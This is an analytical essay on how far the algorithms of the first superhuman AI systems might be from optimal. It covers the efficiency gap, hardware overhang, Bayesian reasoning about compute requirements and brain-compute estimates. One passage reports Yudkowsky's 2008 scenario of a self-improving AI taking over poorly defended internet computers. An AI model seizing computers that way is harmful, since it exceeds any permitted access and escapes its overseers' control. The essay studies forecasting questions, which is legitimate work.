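# How far from optimal the algorithms of the first superhuman AI systems would be

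## What is claimed, and what do its terms mean?

Writers who expect very fast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) commonly claim that the first superhuman systems will run on inefficient software. On this view, if a system is only modestly superhuman, or needs a very large amount of hardware, its algorithms are probably many orders of magnitude less efficient than the best achievable. Better algorithms alone would then allow the same machines to do far more, or far fewer machines to do the same work.

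Suppose a company builds a system slightly better than the leading human experts at research and engineering, and one copy of it fills a data centre like Colossus, which belongs to the AI company xAI. According to the online primer *[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 0. Overview and Foundations* (December 2025), Colossus has the capacity of 300,000 to 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI processors, each of which performs around 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At the lower figure, the system uses about 6 × 10²⁰ operations per second. People who accept the claim expect a better program could do the same work on a small fraction of that hardware, perhaps a single chip, while people who reject it think the system needs most of what it uses.

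### Units of computation

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP/s means FLOPs per second, and an H100 chip has a peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so six OOMs are a factor of a million.

Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce a model. Training one on Colossus for 100 days at full speed, which real training runs never reach, would take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Running compute is the FLOP/s needed to operate one copy of the finished model, 6 × 10²⁰ in the imagined case. Inefficiency in one is little evidence of inefficiency in the other, because a wasteful training method can still produce a model that runs efficiently on a few chips. A claim of inefficiency is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies training or running compute.

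Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a method needs to reach a given ability. A method that gets the same test score from a quarter of the FLOP is four times as efficient. *But won't we run out of data*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a set level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Two years at that pace bring three halvings, an eightfold gain in efficiency. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. A laboratory that makes this eightfold gain and also increases its physical compute tenfold over those two years has eighty times the effective compute.

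Any measurement of this kind compares two methods that reach the same ability. It therefore captures catch-up progress, meaning the fall in the compute needed to match what an earlier frontier model could do, but not the arrival of a new ability. In an analysis of efficiency trends, OpenAI did not try to quantify the progress represented by AlexNet, the neural network whose success at image recognition in 2012 set off the present era of the field. It also warned that it had only a few data points on a few tasks. Catch-up measurements are hard to apply to a claim about the first systems to reach a new ability, because no catch-up has been recorded when those systems first succeed.

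A better algorithm can also reach the same ability with less compute (a downward gain) or more ability with the same compute (an upward gain). A large downward gain can correspond to a much smaller upward one. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, guessed that for an AI of middling sophistication, a 10,000-fold increase in computing power might only make it improve ten times faster. So a system that is "a million times less efficient than it could be" need not become a million times more capable with the best algorithm.

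### The efficiency gap and the meanings of "optimal"

The efficiency gap, or algorithmic slack, has a simple definition:

G = log₁₀(C_first / C_best)

C_first is the compute that the first system uses, and C_best is the least compute that any achievable algorithm would need. Both must refer to the same ability and the same kind of compute, training or running. If one H100 could do the work of the data-centre system, the gap in running compute would be log₁₀(300,000), or about 5.5 OOMs. If the best achievable algorithm still needed a tenth of the data centre's compute, the gap would be 1 OOM.

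The logarithm is useful for comparing intuitions. *Why AI may not foom*, an essay sceptical of rapid self-improvement, argues that software gains run out, giving the example of a program already running at 25% of the attainable efficiency, which can double its efficiency only twice. That program has a gap of 0.6 OOMs, whereas a program with a gap of six OOMs could double its efficiency about twenty times. The essay is right about the arithmetic and about the existence of a ceiling, but its example doesn't establish the starting percentage, which is what the whole dispute is about.

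Whether the claim is true depends largely on what "best" means. If it means *best known*, and the developers used the best method they had, the gap is zero by definition when the first system succeeds. The claim would then be false at that point and could become true only later, as people found better methods.

If "optimal" means *best possible*, the gap is as large as it can be, but nobody can measure it. For a narrow task such as sorting a list, mathematicians can prove that any method that works by comparing items needs at least a certain number of comparisons. Being "slightly better than a human expert" is not that kind of task. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021), a survey of progress in computer science, separates computer chess ratings and weather prediction from algorithms proper because such benchmarks lack either a mathematically defined problem or a verifiably optimal answer.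 Even for a well-defined problem, there is no general procedure for finding the most efficient program. *Why AI may not foom* makes this point when it calls the task uncomputable in the general case.

The *best achievable by humans* lies between these, and means whatever human researchers would find if they kept at it for decades. This reading gives the claim content without requiring us to know the unknowable. Its boundary is still imprecise, since a superhuman system might find algorithms that people never would, and the compute those need also counts as C_best if the concern is how far AI could improve itself. Two writers whose estimates of the gap differ by several OOMs may agree on every fact but have different searchers in mind.

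### The argument in premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The first design that works comes out of a search that stops at success.
2. Nothing makes the human level a natural ceiling for algorithms.
3. The brain shows that modest hardware can suffice for human-level ability.
4. So a system that barely passes the human level on huge hardware lies far from the best achievable.

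A search that stops at success can be described with two quantities. Let H(t) be the most hardware any developer can assemble at time t, and let C_known(t) be the compute that the best method known at that time needs for superhuman work. H rises as companies build data centres, and C_known falls as researchers improve their methods. The first superhuman system becomes possible when H reaches C_known. That condition does not include C_best, so H and C_known could meet one OOM above it or ten.

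Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, imagines civilisation flipping through a deck of AI projects until it turns up one that develops quickly. He also has an argument that the winning card need not be sophisticated. Natural selection produced human intelligence by point mutation, random recombination and differential survival, with no foresight and no model of what it was building. If so crude a process could hit the target, a design can hit it without being refined. (Selection did spend an enormous number of trials on the job, so this is evidence about the sophistication of the designer and not about the cost of the search.)

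An obvious objection to this premise is that engineers, unlike natural selection, tune a system at every stage of its development. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* argued along these lines that the working core of an AI would probably be small and already well optimised, while the "mind" itself would consist of a vast number of learned coefficients that nobody could easily rewrite. That was a good guess about today's large neural networks. But it is a weaker objection to the premise than it seems, because well-tuned code can implement a wasteful method. A carefully optimised program that searches every page of a phone book is still slower than a careless one that uses the alphabetical order. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has made a stronger, economic form of the objection, which is that competition would remove the waste in advance.

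Yudkowsky gives two reasons to think that intelligence has no ceiling at the human level. The first is that there is no known reason for intelligence to become steeply harder to build just past that level. The second is that experimental psychology suggests the brain's design is not near its limit. Most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and they fail simple logic puzzles, even though the brain has about 10¹⁴ processing elements.

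Yudkowsky also presents the best case against his own view. Perhaps most of what separates humans from chimpanzees came from thresholds that a species can cross only once, such as language, which lets knowledge accumulate across generations, or a general capacity for abstraction. In *Schild's Ladder*, the novelist Greg Egan imagines a theorem that a mind at the human level can think anything thinkable. If humans have already crossed all the great thresholds, better algorithms might add little. Yudkowsky replies that he can believe in past thresholds but doubts that so young a species is already 99% of the way over them, rather than 10% or 0.03%. This is a judgement of plausibility with no measurement behind the percentages, and he does not claim one.

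The reasoning has another gap. The absence of a ceiling means that minds well above the human level are possible, but G is a quantity of *compute at fixed ability*. Vastly superhuman minds could be possible even if human-level work requires an irreducible amount of compute, close to what the first system uses. To conclude that G is large, one has to add that the understanding that improves performance at the top also reduces the compute needed for human-level work. Better methods often do both, but not necessarily in equal measure, so there could be much room to increase ability and little room to reduce compute.

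The brain enters as an upper bound. If human brains reach human-level ability on C_brain, and if engineers could achieve something as good, then C_best is at most C_brain and

G ≥ log₁₀(C_first / C_brain).

Comparing AI with the brain gives only a lower bound on the gap from optimal, because the brain may itself be inefficient. The 2025 primer *[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 0. Overview and Foundations* asserts that the brain's learning algorithm is likely far more efficient than current deep learning, but that the brain is still "almost certainly nowhere near optimal". *If Anyone Builds It* states the bound in terms of energy. People run on about 100 watts, so nothing fundamental rules out a general intelligence that draws no more power than a large light bulb. But power is an imperfect measure of algorithmic efficiency, since a brain could use less power than a data centre simply by having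 more energy-efficient hardware. Separating the algorithm from the hardware requires an estimate of the brain's computation in FLOP/s. Such estimates vary widely, and on some of them a single H100 already performs as much computation as a brain.

### Inferring from modest ability, and from large hardware

The claim as usually put runs together two inferences that need different evidence.

One argument starts from *modest ability*. Possible minds extend far above the human level, and the first superhuman system is only just above it, so the system probably uses an early and poor method. This inference uses no figure for hardware and would apply equally to a program on a laptop. It also gives no numerical estimate of how far the method is from optimal.

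Modest ability in the first superhuman system is weaker evidence than it seems that its algorithms are far from optimal. If progress comes in small steps, the first system to pass any threshold will pass it only slightly, whether its algorithms are dreadful or nearly perfect. A near-optimal design held back by a shortage of chips would also have modest ability. Since we would expect modest ability under both hypotheses, observing it should hardly change anyone's view of which is true. This version of the claim rests instead on the prior expectation that a search that stops at success will stop early, and on the view that much better algorithms are possible. Modest ability alone shouldn't persuade someone who doubts either assumption.

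The inference from *large hardware* starts from C_first. If C_best does not depend on how many chips a developer bought, each additional factor of ten in C_first adds one to G. An advantage of this inference is that readers can put numbers into it. Its weakness is that some work may need a lot of compute even with the best algorithms, in which case C_best is large too.

The passage that people might cite for this version is more careful. Yudkowsky was discussing the hope that a slow AI spread over vast amounts of hardware would give its makers time to react. He answered that, other things being equal, the more hardware an AI occupies and the worse its algorithms, the more it stands to gain from better ones. He assumes the poor algorithms rather than inferring them from the amount of hardware, and he adds that he is generally uncertain about the point.

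He has a separate reason for expecting large gains on large machines, which does not depend on existing algorithms being wasteful. An innovation that costs a million dollars and improves every process by 1% is a terrible purchase for a company worth ten million dollars and an excellent one for a company worth a billion. Similarly, an improvement to an algorithm is worth more when more hardware runs it, even if the algorithm is already close to optimal and only small improvements remain. A large payoff from better software on a large machine therefore does not prove that the original software was poor.

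The two inferences do support each other at one point. The brain bounds C_best only for abilities that brains have. No brain can do in an afternoon what all of science could not do in a century, so the brain provides no bound for a system that can. For a system that is barely superhuman, the comparison is fair, or nearly so. The inference from large hardware is therefore strongest when the system's ability is modest, and the data-centre example (slightly better than experts, 300,000 chips) is the most favourable case that its defenders could choose.

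### Hardware overhang

The efficiency gap is often confused with a related idea, hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines an overhang as a situation in which enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software. Many such systems can then run as soon as the first one does. The alternative is that someone develops the software while the hardware to run it is still expensive.

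The number of copies that can run at once is H / C, where H is the available hardware and C is the running compute of one copy. A system that needs one H100 could run in 300,000 copies on Colossus from the first day, which is an overhang. The data-centre system of the opening example needs all the available hardware to run a single copy, so it has no overhang in this sense. But if it has an efficiency gap of G orders of magnitude and researchers close that gap, the same building can run 10ᴳ copies. The efficiency gap is therefore a potential overhang that better software would create. The 2025 primer suggests that such a building could in principle also operate more like one "gigabrain" than like many separate minds, because the chips in a data centre exchange data very quickly.

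*Hard Takeoff* uses the word more loosely, and one of its senses is *serial speed*, the number of steps that can happen one after another per second. A processor of that era ran at 2 GHz, or two billion steps per second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times per second. The ratio is twenty million, more than seven OOMs. G doesn't measure serial speed because it counts only total operations. Two algorithms with identical FLOP can differ enormously in how long they take if one splits into parallel pieces and the other is a long chain in which each step needs the result of the one before.

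Overhangs and gaps interest forecasters mainly because AI might exploit them. Forethought, a research organisation, uses the term "software intelligence explosion" for a runaway loop in which AI systems develop better AI through software alone, on existing hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that the limits of chip manufacturing would not slow such a loop. The loop would still end, at the latest when it reached the effective limit, beyond which better software can no longer improve results on given hardware. The gap is one measure of how far away that limit is when the loop begins.

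### Who has argued for it

The oldest argument related to the claim is about hardware. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, attribute versions of it to Ray Solomonoff (1985), Vernor Vinge (1993) and Hans Moravec (1999). According to this argument, processing power exceeding that of the human brain will become cheap within a few decades, and people will probably develop the software within two decades after that, so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. The argument uses the brain to estimate how much hardware is sufficient, and does not address how far the resulting software would be from the best achievable.

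That question became more explicit in late 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the future of AI on the blog Overcoming Bias, in a series of posts later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson expected gradual change like that of the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts. Yudkowsky expected sudden change. He wrote in *Hard Takeoff* that computing hardware had "run so far ahead of AI theory" that people owned incredibly fast computers they did not know how to use for thinking. He suspected that a correctly designed midsize cluster could do high-grade thinking much faster than a human even if it had less total computing power than a brain, which in the notation above means that C_best is below C_brain. He acknowledged that physics limits what finite hardware can do, but held that his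 prediction still stands if those limits are very high relative to human brains.

In 2008, Yudkowsky had in mind mostly waste outside the AI. His example was a program on a thousand processors, improving itself so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years, until it took over the poorly defended computers of the internet. By 2013 he was also writing about waste inside the system, and called it extremely plausible that an AI of human design would start out with a "huge excess burden of serial difficulty", so that better algorithms or more hardware could make it much faster, possibly all at once. This is close to an early explicit statement that the first systems would be far from optimal, and no other comes closer, but it concerns serial steps and doesn't say how many OOMs "huge" means. In the same work he admitted that he found it hard to analyse an AI that already filled a large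 share of the world's computers, because he expected AI to depend much more on algorithms than on quantities of hardware. That case has become ordinary with the data centres of the 2020s.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the question of takeoff speed to a wider public. Bostrom calls resistance to improvement "recalcitrance", and the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 6* record his view that the recalcitrance of hardware is potentially low, since a project might grow by orders of magnitude by buying more hardware. This argument, too, relies on idle hardware. One participant in the group asked why the developers would not already have used any spare resources while the system was below the human level.

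Yudkowsky and Soares's online answers of 2025 make limited use of the comparison with people. If Anyone Builds It argues that shortages of data or electricity will not stop AI for long, because humans prove that minds can get by on much less of both. This supports the premise about modest hardware but gives no estimate for the first superhuman system. The primer of December 2025 goes furthest in estimating the room for improvement. Its author, answering a reader, wrote that a data centre running superintelligently crafted software could make technological progress at least hundreds of times faster than humanity, and that algorithms only as good as the brain's would probably make it tens of times faster. He described these as theoretical upper limits, and did not predict that anyone would reach them before there were self-replicating factories that make AI chips.

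## When is a large hardware requirement evidence of an inefficient algorithm?

A system may need a large computer because its program is poor or because its task is hard, and the size of the computer alone cannot settle which. In logarithms, the compute that the first system uses (x) is the sum of the least compute that the task needs (t) and the efficiency gap (g):

x = t + g.

Nobody knows the minimum amount of hardware a task requires, so a large hardware requirement could come from the task itself, an inefficient algorithm, or both.

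Forecasters faced a version of this problem in 2018, when OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest machine-learning projects was doubling about every three months. Many readers took this as a sign that powerful AI was close. In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* (revised in 2019), Ben Garfinkel pointed out that the figures also supported the opposite reading. If people had been underestimating the growth of compute, they had been overestimating how much a given amount of compute achieved. The systems' abilities were already public, and the news was that they had taken more compute than people thought, so x went up while ability stayed the same. Garfinkel's argument leaves open whether the extra compute belonged to t or to g.

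### Dividing the surprise between task and algorithm

Probability theory gives a rule for the division. Suppose that before seeing the system a forecaster describes t by a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t, describes g by another with mean μ_g and standard deviation σ_g, and treats the two as independent. Then x has mean μ_t + μ_g and variance σ_t² + σ_g². The covariance of g with x is σ_g², because g enters the sum directly and t has no connection with it. For normal quantities, the best estimate of one given the other lies on a straight line whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance of the observed quantity. So the expected gap after the observation is

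E[g | x] = μ_g + (x − μ_t − μ_g) × σ_g² / (σ_g² + σ_t²).

The term in brackets is how far the observed compute exceeds what the forecaster expected. The fraction is the share of this excess that the forecaster attributes to the gap, with the rest attributed to the task.

Suppose, for illustration, that the forecaster expects the best achievable algorithm to need 10¹⁴ FLOP/s of running compute (μ_t = 14) and expects a gap of 3 OOMs, with a standard deviation of 2. The expected total is 17, so if the first system needs 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, the surprise is 2 OOMs. If the forecaster is fairly sure about the task (σ_t = 1), the fraction is 4/5 and the expected gap rises from 3 to 4.6 OOMs. If the forecaster is very unsure about the task (σ_t = 3), the fraction is 4/13 and the expected gap rises only to 3.6. The chance that the gap exceeds 3 OOMs rises from 50% to about 96% in the first case and about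 64% in the second.

So a large hardware requirement is strong evidence of inefficiency only for someone who already has a good idea of what the task needs. The prior also matters, and it supplied 3 of the 4.6 OOMs. A sceptic might expect a gap of 1 OOM, give or take 0.5, and be very unsure what the task needs. The same system requires 4 OOMs more hardware than the sceptic expected, but the sceptic's expected gap rises only from 1.0 to 1.1, because they attribute nearly all of the excess to the task needing more than they thought. Two people can therefore apply the rule correctly to the same data centre and still disagree about the gap by several OOMs.

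It is easy to separate waste from necessary computation when someone knows how much the task requires. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* describes a test with two random matrices (tables of numbers) of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. A standard software library multiplied them in about 40 milliseconds, while a simple hand-written loop took 130 to 140 seconds, more than 3,000 times as long. The task therefore needs at most about 40 milliseconds, and the loop's excess of 3.5 OOMs is all waste. But both programs perform roughly the same two billion multiplications and additions. The loop loses its time interpreting its own instructions and fetching numbers from memory, so it wastes a great deal of machine time but hardly any FLOP. A requirement stated in chips can therefore reflect a good deal of poor engineering as well as poor algorithms.

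### How the priors could be wrong

A normal distribution is convenient for g but not quite right, because it assigns about a 7% probability to a gap below zero, which the definition rules out. Truncating it at zero changes the result only slightly, from 3.6 to 3.7.

A more serious problem is that gaps may come in two kinds. Forethought cites a survey of algorithms across computer science. It found that, for problems with very large datasets, nearly half of the classes of algorithm had seen almost no gain in efficiency over several decades, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency more than once a year on average. Some of the classes that barely improved may have been near optimal from early on, while others may have had room for improvement that nobody had found.

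Suppose there is an even chance of no gap at all and an even chance of a gap centred on 6 OOMs with a standard deviation of 2, so the average is still 3. With the task's standard deviation at 3, an observation of 19 raises the expected gap to 4.3, more than before, because this forecaster starts out more uncertain about g. But there is still about a one-in-four chance that the gap is zero. An average of 4.3 OOMs describes neither possibility well, and a reader who wants to know whether better software could transform the system needs the probability of each.

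It is also doubtful that t and g are independent. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the ability of AI systems as a function of training compute and algorithms, and lets investment in compute contribute to algorithmic progress. A hard task delays the first system until computers are larger. If compute does help researchers find better methods, the larger computers would help them narrow the gap during the delay, so a large t would tend to go with a small g.

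If c is the covariance between the gap and the task, the fraction in the rule becomes (σ_g² + c) / (σ_g² + σ_t² + 2c). With a correlation of −0.5, the forecaster who was very unsure about the task ends at 3.3 OOMs instead of 3.6. The forecaster who was fairly sure about the task ends at 5.0 instead of 4.6, because that forecaster is more uncertain about the gap, and the task now offsets part of it. The correlation moves the two forecasters in opposite directions, so it doesn't generally favor either side of the dispute.

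### What an upper bound adds

The inference is much stronger with an upper bound on the compute the task needs, which the human brain may provide. If b is the logarithm of that bound, the gap is at least x − b, whatever the forecaster believed beforehand. For example, if b is 15 and the system needs 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, the gap is at least 4 OOMs. Each further factor of ten in the requirement raises this minimum by one OOM, whereas without the bound it raised the expected gap by only 0.8 or 0.3 OOMs.

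The table compares the two forecasters with and without a bound of 15. Its lower half uses 20.8, the base-10 logarithm of the imagined data-centre system's 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

| Observed compute (log₁₀ FLOP/s) | What is known about the task | Expected gap, task SD 1 | Expected gap, task SD 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | no bound | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| 19 | at most 15 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| 20.8 | no bound | 6.0 | 4.2 |
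| 20.8 | at most 15 | 6.6 | 6.7 |

Without the bound, the forecasters disagree by 1 order of magnitude in the milder case and by almost 2 in the other. Adding the bound brings them close to agreement because it rules out the possibility that the task needs enormous compute even with the best possible program, which is what kept the second forecaster's estimate low.

Any error in the bound changes the floor by the same amount, so if the true limit is 17 instead of 15, the floor falls by 2 OOMs. The bound must also refer to the same ability as the observation, and there are many ways to get this wrong.

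### Budgets, copies and training

Developers tend to use all the hardware they can afford, so the size of a cluster partly reflects their budget, and even an efficient algorithm may run on a very large one. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* argues that better algorithms will probably increase spending on compute, even as a share of the whole economy. Many people had predicted that demand for AI chips would fall after the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models with unusually few resources. Forethought observes that developers can use an efficiency gain to build a cheaper model of the same ability, as OpenAI mostly did in going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo, or a more capable model at the same or greater cost, as with GPT-4. They generally much prefer to build the more capable model.

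The inference depends on how much hardware the system needs, which engineers can in principle measure by running the same program on fewer and fewer chips until it no longer passes the test of ability. If the data-centre system still beats the experts on a tenth of its chips, x drops by 1 and so does any floor that depends on it. Garfinkel's caution about OpenAI's figures also applies here. They describe only the best-funded projects, and he thinks they imply little about future progress if that progress depends on the compute that talented researchers typically have.

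Another mistake is to treat a building full of copies as one system. Forethought estimates that the computing power used to train a leading model today can probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words per second. If Colossus ran 300,000 copies of a superhuman researcher, one per chip, each copy would use 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so x would be 15.3. That is below the 17 that the forecasters expected, so the same building would be evidence of efficiency. The expected gap would fall to 1.6 OOMs for the forecaster who is fairly sure about the task and 2.5 for the other.

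Counting copies is not always the right correction. Forethought warns that the first systems to automate AI research might need to "think" for thousands of seconds to do as much useful work as an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. If each copy occupies one chip and needs 1,000 seconds for every expert second, matching one expert at human speed takes 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and the expected gaps become 4.0 and 3.4. Algorithms should therefore be compared by the compute they use per unit of work at the required quality. By this measure, a thousand copies count as one system if they must pool their efforts to solve a problem, rather than each solving its own.

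Training compute misleads in a different way when it is compared with what one worker does, because developers train a model once and then run many copies. A 100-day training run on Colossus uses 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. One copy on one chip uses about 6 × 10²² FLOP in a year, so it would take some 80,000 years to use as much. If 300,000 copies work for a year, training adds only about a quarter to the compute used to run them.

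Developers can often train a smaller model for longer than they would if they were minimizing training compute alone, and so get similar ability from a model that takes less compute to run. Suppose doubling the training compute halves the running compute. With 300,000 copies at work, the savings would offset the extra training compute in a little over six months. An outsider who looked only at the training run would see twice the necessary compute and infer a poor algorithm, even though the developer had chosen the method that used less compute overall. Developers can also make the opposite trade, because models that reason at length before answering gain ability by using more running compute, which may reduce the training they need. To infer from either kind of compute how far an algorithm is from optimal, a forecaster has to know what the developer was trying to save.

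### Breadth and uneven ability

A model that knows thousands of fields does a larger task than any one brain. The same program may answer questions about medieval law, write software and translate Korean, and its developers must supply enough compute for all of it. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* described AI as getting better at many tasks at once, rather than becoming superhuman in a few narrow ones. If that breadth requires at least ten times the compute that a single expert's work does, a bound taken from one expert is too low by 1 OOM, and the floor on the algorithm's inefficiency is too high by the same amount.

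The size of this correction depends on the system's task. If the system must replace a whole university, the task requires breadth, so the breadth belongs in t. If the system only has to design chips, but knows medieval law because its makers don't know how to train a good engineer without it, the surplus knowledge is an inefficiency and belongs in g. The correction is also likely to be smaller than the number of fields suggests, since nearly all of them draw on language, mathematics and general reasoning.

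Uneven ability makes "modestly superhuman" ambiguous. A system can be far better than people at recalling facts, slightly better at programming and worse at planning a long experiment. It will beat experts at research as a whole only when its weakest important skill is good enough, so that skill determines how much compute the system needs. Suppose that skill needs 10¹⁹ FLOP/s with the known methods, while the others would have needed 10¹⁵. The observed requirement of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s is then evidence about the methods for that one skill, but very little evidence about the methods for the rest. An observer who judges the system by its weakest skill, and overlooks how far it exceeds people elsewhere, will count some of the compute behind its other abilities as waste.

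A system can need a lot of hardware because its method is poor, even when its task is relatively easy. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Steven Byrnes, 2023) reports that 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at human parity, five years after someone first demonstrates AGI. Byrnes thought the figure too high by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, but on reflection he suspected that he and the forecasters had different abilities in mind. He meant a system that could invent science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, which he was confident would take important new ideas. The Metaculus test set a much lower bar, and he thought a massive language model might pass it by something like brute force. If so, the system that passes the easier test could need more hardware than one that later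 passes the harder test using better ideas.

### Crossing the line at the largest budget

If the first superhuman system is only modestly better than humans, that is weak evidence that its algorithms are far from optimal, because small steps between systems would produce the same result however good the algorithms were. For instance, if each generation has four times the effective compute of the last, the first to pass the human level will have between one and four times the effective compute needed to reach it, and typically about twice as much. A large overshoot would be more informative. If a single new method took a system from well below the best experts to far above them on the same hardware, the earlier methods must have been far from optimal, but the jump would not show how far from optimal the new method was.

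If a system becomes superhuman on the largest machine anyone can afford, this shows that the largest machine has only just become big enough for the best known method. The gap between that method and an optimal one could still be any size. A method a thousand times less efficient would also have become superhuman on the largest machine of its day, but later, when that machine was a thousand times bigger.

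In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Anders Sandberg writes that people who think hardware is the limit on AI should expect the first human-level AI to need nearly all the computing power researchers can afford, with little to spare for extra copies. Those who think software is the limit should expect a hardware overhang by the time somebody has the right ideas. A first system that fills the largest machine fits the hardware view, but it doesn't show that the software was good, because hardware was the limit only for the methods people had. A better method might have worked years earlier on a smaller machine.

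Defenders of the claim can argue from the fact that no system crossed the threshold earlier. An algorithm that needs g orders of magnitude less compute could have run on the largest machine available g × T years earlier, where T is the number of years the largest machines take to grow tenfold. At the rate OpenAI reported in 2018, T is about ten months, so an algorithm a thousand times more efficient could have crossed the threshold two and a half years earlier. If the largest machines double only once a year, it could have done so ten years earlier. Since no system did, nobody was using such an algorithm. Either people had not found one, or none exists because the task needs nearly the whole machine.

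The second possibility requires the minimum compute for the task to fall just below the capacity of the largest machine, although it could have fallen anywhere across many OOMs. For a forecaster who is very unsure about the task, an observation of 19 leaves only about a one in twenty chance that the gap is under 1 OOM, so near-optimal algorithms would *probably* have crossed earlier. A sceptic who expected a small gap from the start can still reject this conclusion and say that the machine had to grow until it was large enough.

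Evidence about the years just before AI passes the human level could help show whether a large hardware requirement reflects an inefficient algorithm. If the compute that known methods needed was still falling tenfold every couple of years, a near-optimal first system would be an odd coincidence, since the fall would have to end just as AI passed the human level. If it had hardly fallen for a decade while hardware grew, it would be more plausible that a good method already existed and only needed a large enough computer, though a field stuck on a bad method would look the same. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that if software progress is really fast, the leading laboratories could build AGI with much less compute than today's software would need, and so perhaps much sooner.

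Byrnes doubts that the first AGI will need one of the world's biggest clusters. People experiment far more on small clusters than on huge ones, and a start-up or a university group might find a method that improves much faster with scale, then bring it to human level on the hardware it already has. If he is wrong and the first system fills the largest cluster, then all the experiments on small clusters failed to produce a method that needs less hardware. This makes it somewhat more likely that no such method exists, or at least that people cannot easily find one.

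*Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* reports experiments on which innovations made language models more efficient. Most gave small gains that were the same at every scale and totaled less than tenfold. Two others, whose benefit grew with scale, account for 91% of the gains when the researchers extrapolate to training runs of 2 × 10²³ FLOP. These were the move from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network for text, to the transformers used in today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. At small scale, algorithmic progress was several orders of magnitude smaller than people had thought.

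A method of this kind shows little advantage on a small machine, so researchers may have no reason to choose it, or even notice it, until large machines exist. Good algorithms and large computers would then tend to arrive together. The absence of superhuman AI before that point would still show that nobody had used a near-optimal algorithm on a smaller machine, but it would be weaker evidence that the first superhuman system uses a poor algorithm.

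## What does the human brain show about the compute that is needed?

The bound of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the table above is the central figure from Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training who then worked for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing power would be enough to do any mental task that a human brain can do, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods, and he warned that the science was far from settled.

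### Counting the brain's signals

Carlsmith gives most weight to a method that starts from the brain's cells. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, which send electrical pulses called spikes to one another through 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ junctions called synapses. Carlsmith thinks each neuron spikes between 0.1 and 1 times a second. Multiplying the number of synapses by this rate gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses every second.

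An arriving spike makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire, and a simple model of this takes about one FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s across the brain. Working out whether a neuron should fire takes another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, depending on how detailed the model is. For 10¹¹ neurons, that is also 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thinks learning plausibly fits in the same range. The brain's other signals, such as slow chemical ones, probably add little because they are slower, rarer or less precise.

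This calculation ignores most of a cell's chemistry. In a shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith explains that a process inside a neuron matters to the brain's performance only if it changes the signals the neuron sends, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out the rest. Nobody knows how detailed such a model must be. One group of researchers imitated a single neuron with a deep neural network so large that modeling the whole brain this way might take 10²¹ FLOP/s. But neurons are noisy and often duplicate each other's work, so a model may not need every one. Carlsmith finds the arguments for a lower figure more convincing than those for a higher one.

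His other methods provide rough checks. One starts with the compute needed for a task that computers can already do, then scales up from the part of the brain that does that task to the whole brain. For example, an image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at the ten images a second that people can recognize. Carlsmith's middle guess is that fully human performance would take 100 times as much, and that this task uses 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's capacity. The whole brain then comes to 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, though he admits that he more or less made up these inputs. Another method calculates how many operations a computer could physically perform on the brain's 20 watts, and the last compares how fast brains and computers move information.

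The table shows each result and the minimum efficiency gap it would imply for the imagined data-centre system, which uses 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

| Basis of the estimate | Enough to match the brain (FLOP/s) | Minimum gap (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes arriving at synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 3.8 to 7.8 |
| Visual cortex, from image recognition | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3.3 to 7.8 |
| Retina, from a simple account of what it detects | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ | 5.8 to 8.8 |
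| Retina, from deep neural networks | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ | 0.8 to 4.8 |
| Communication, by comparison with supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3.3 to 4.8 |
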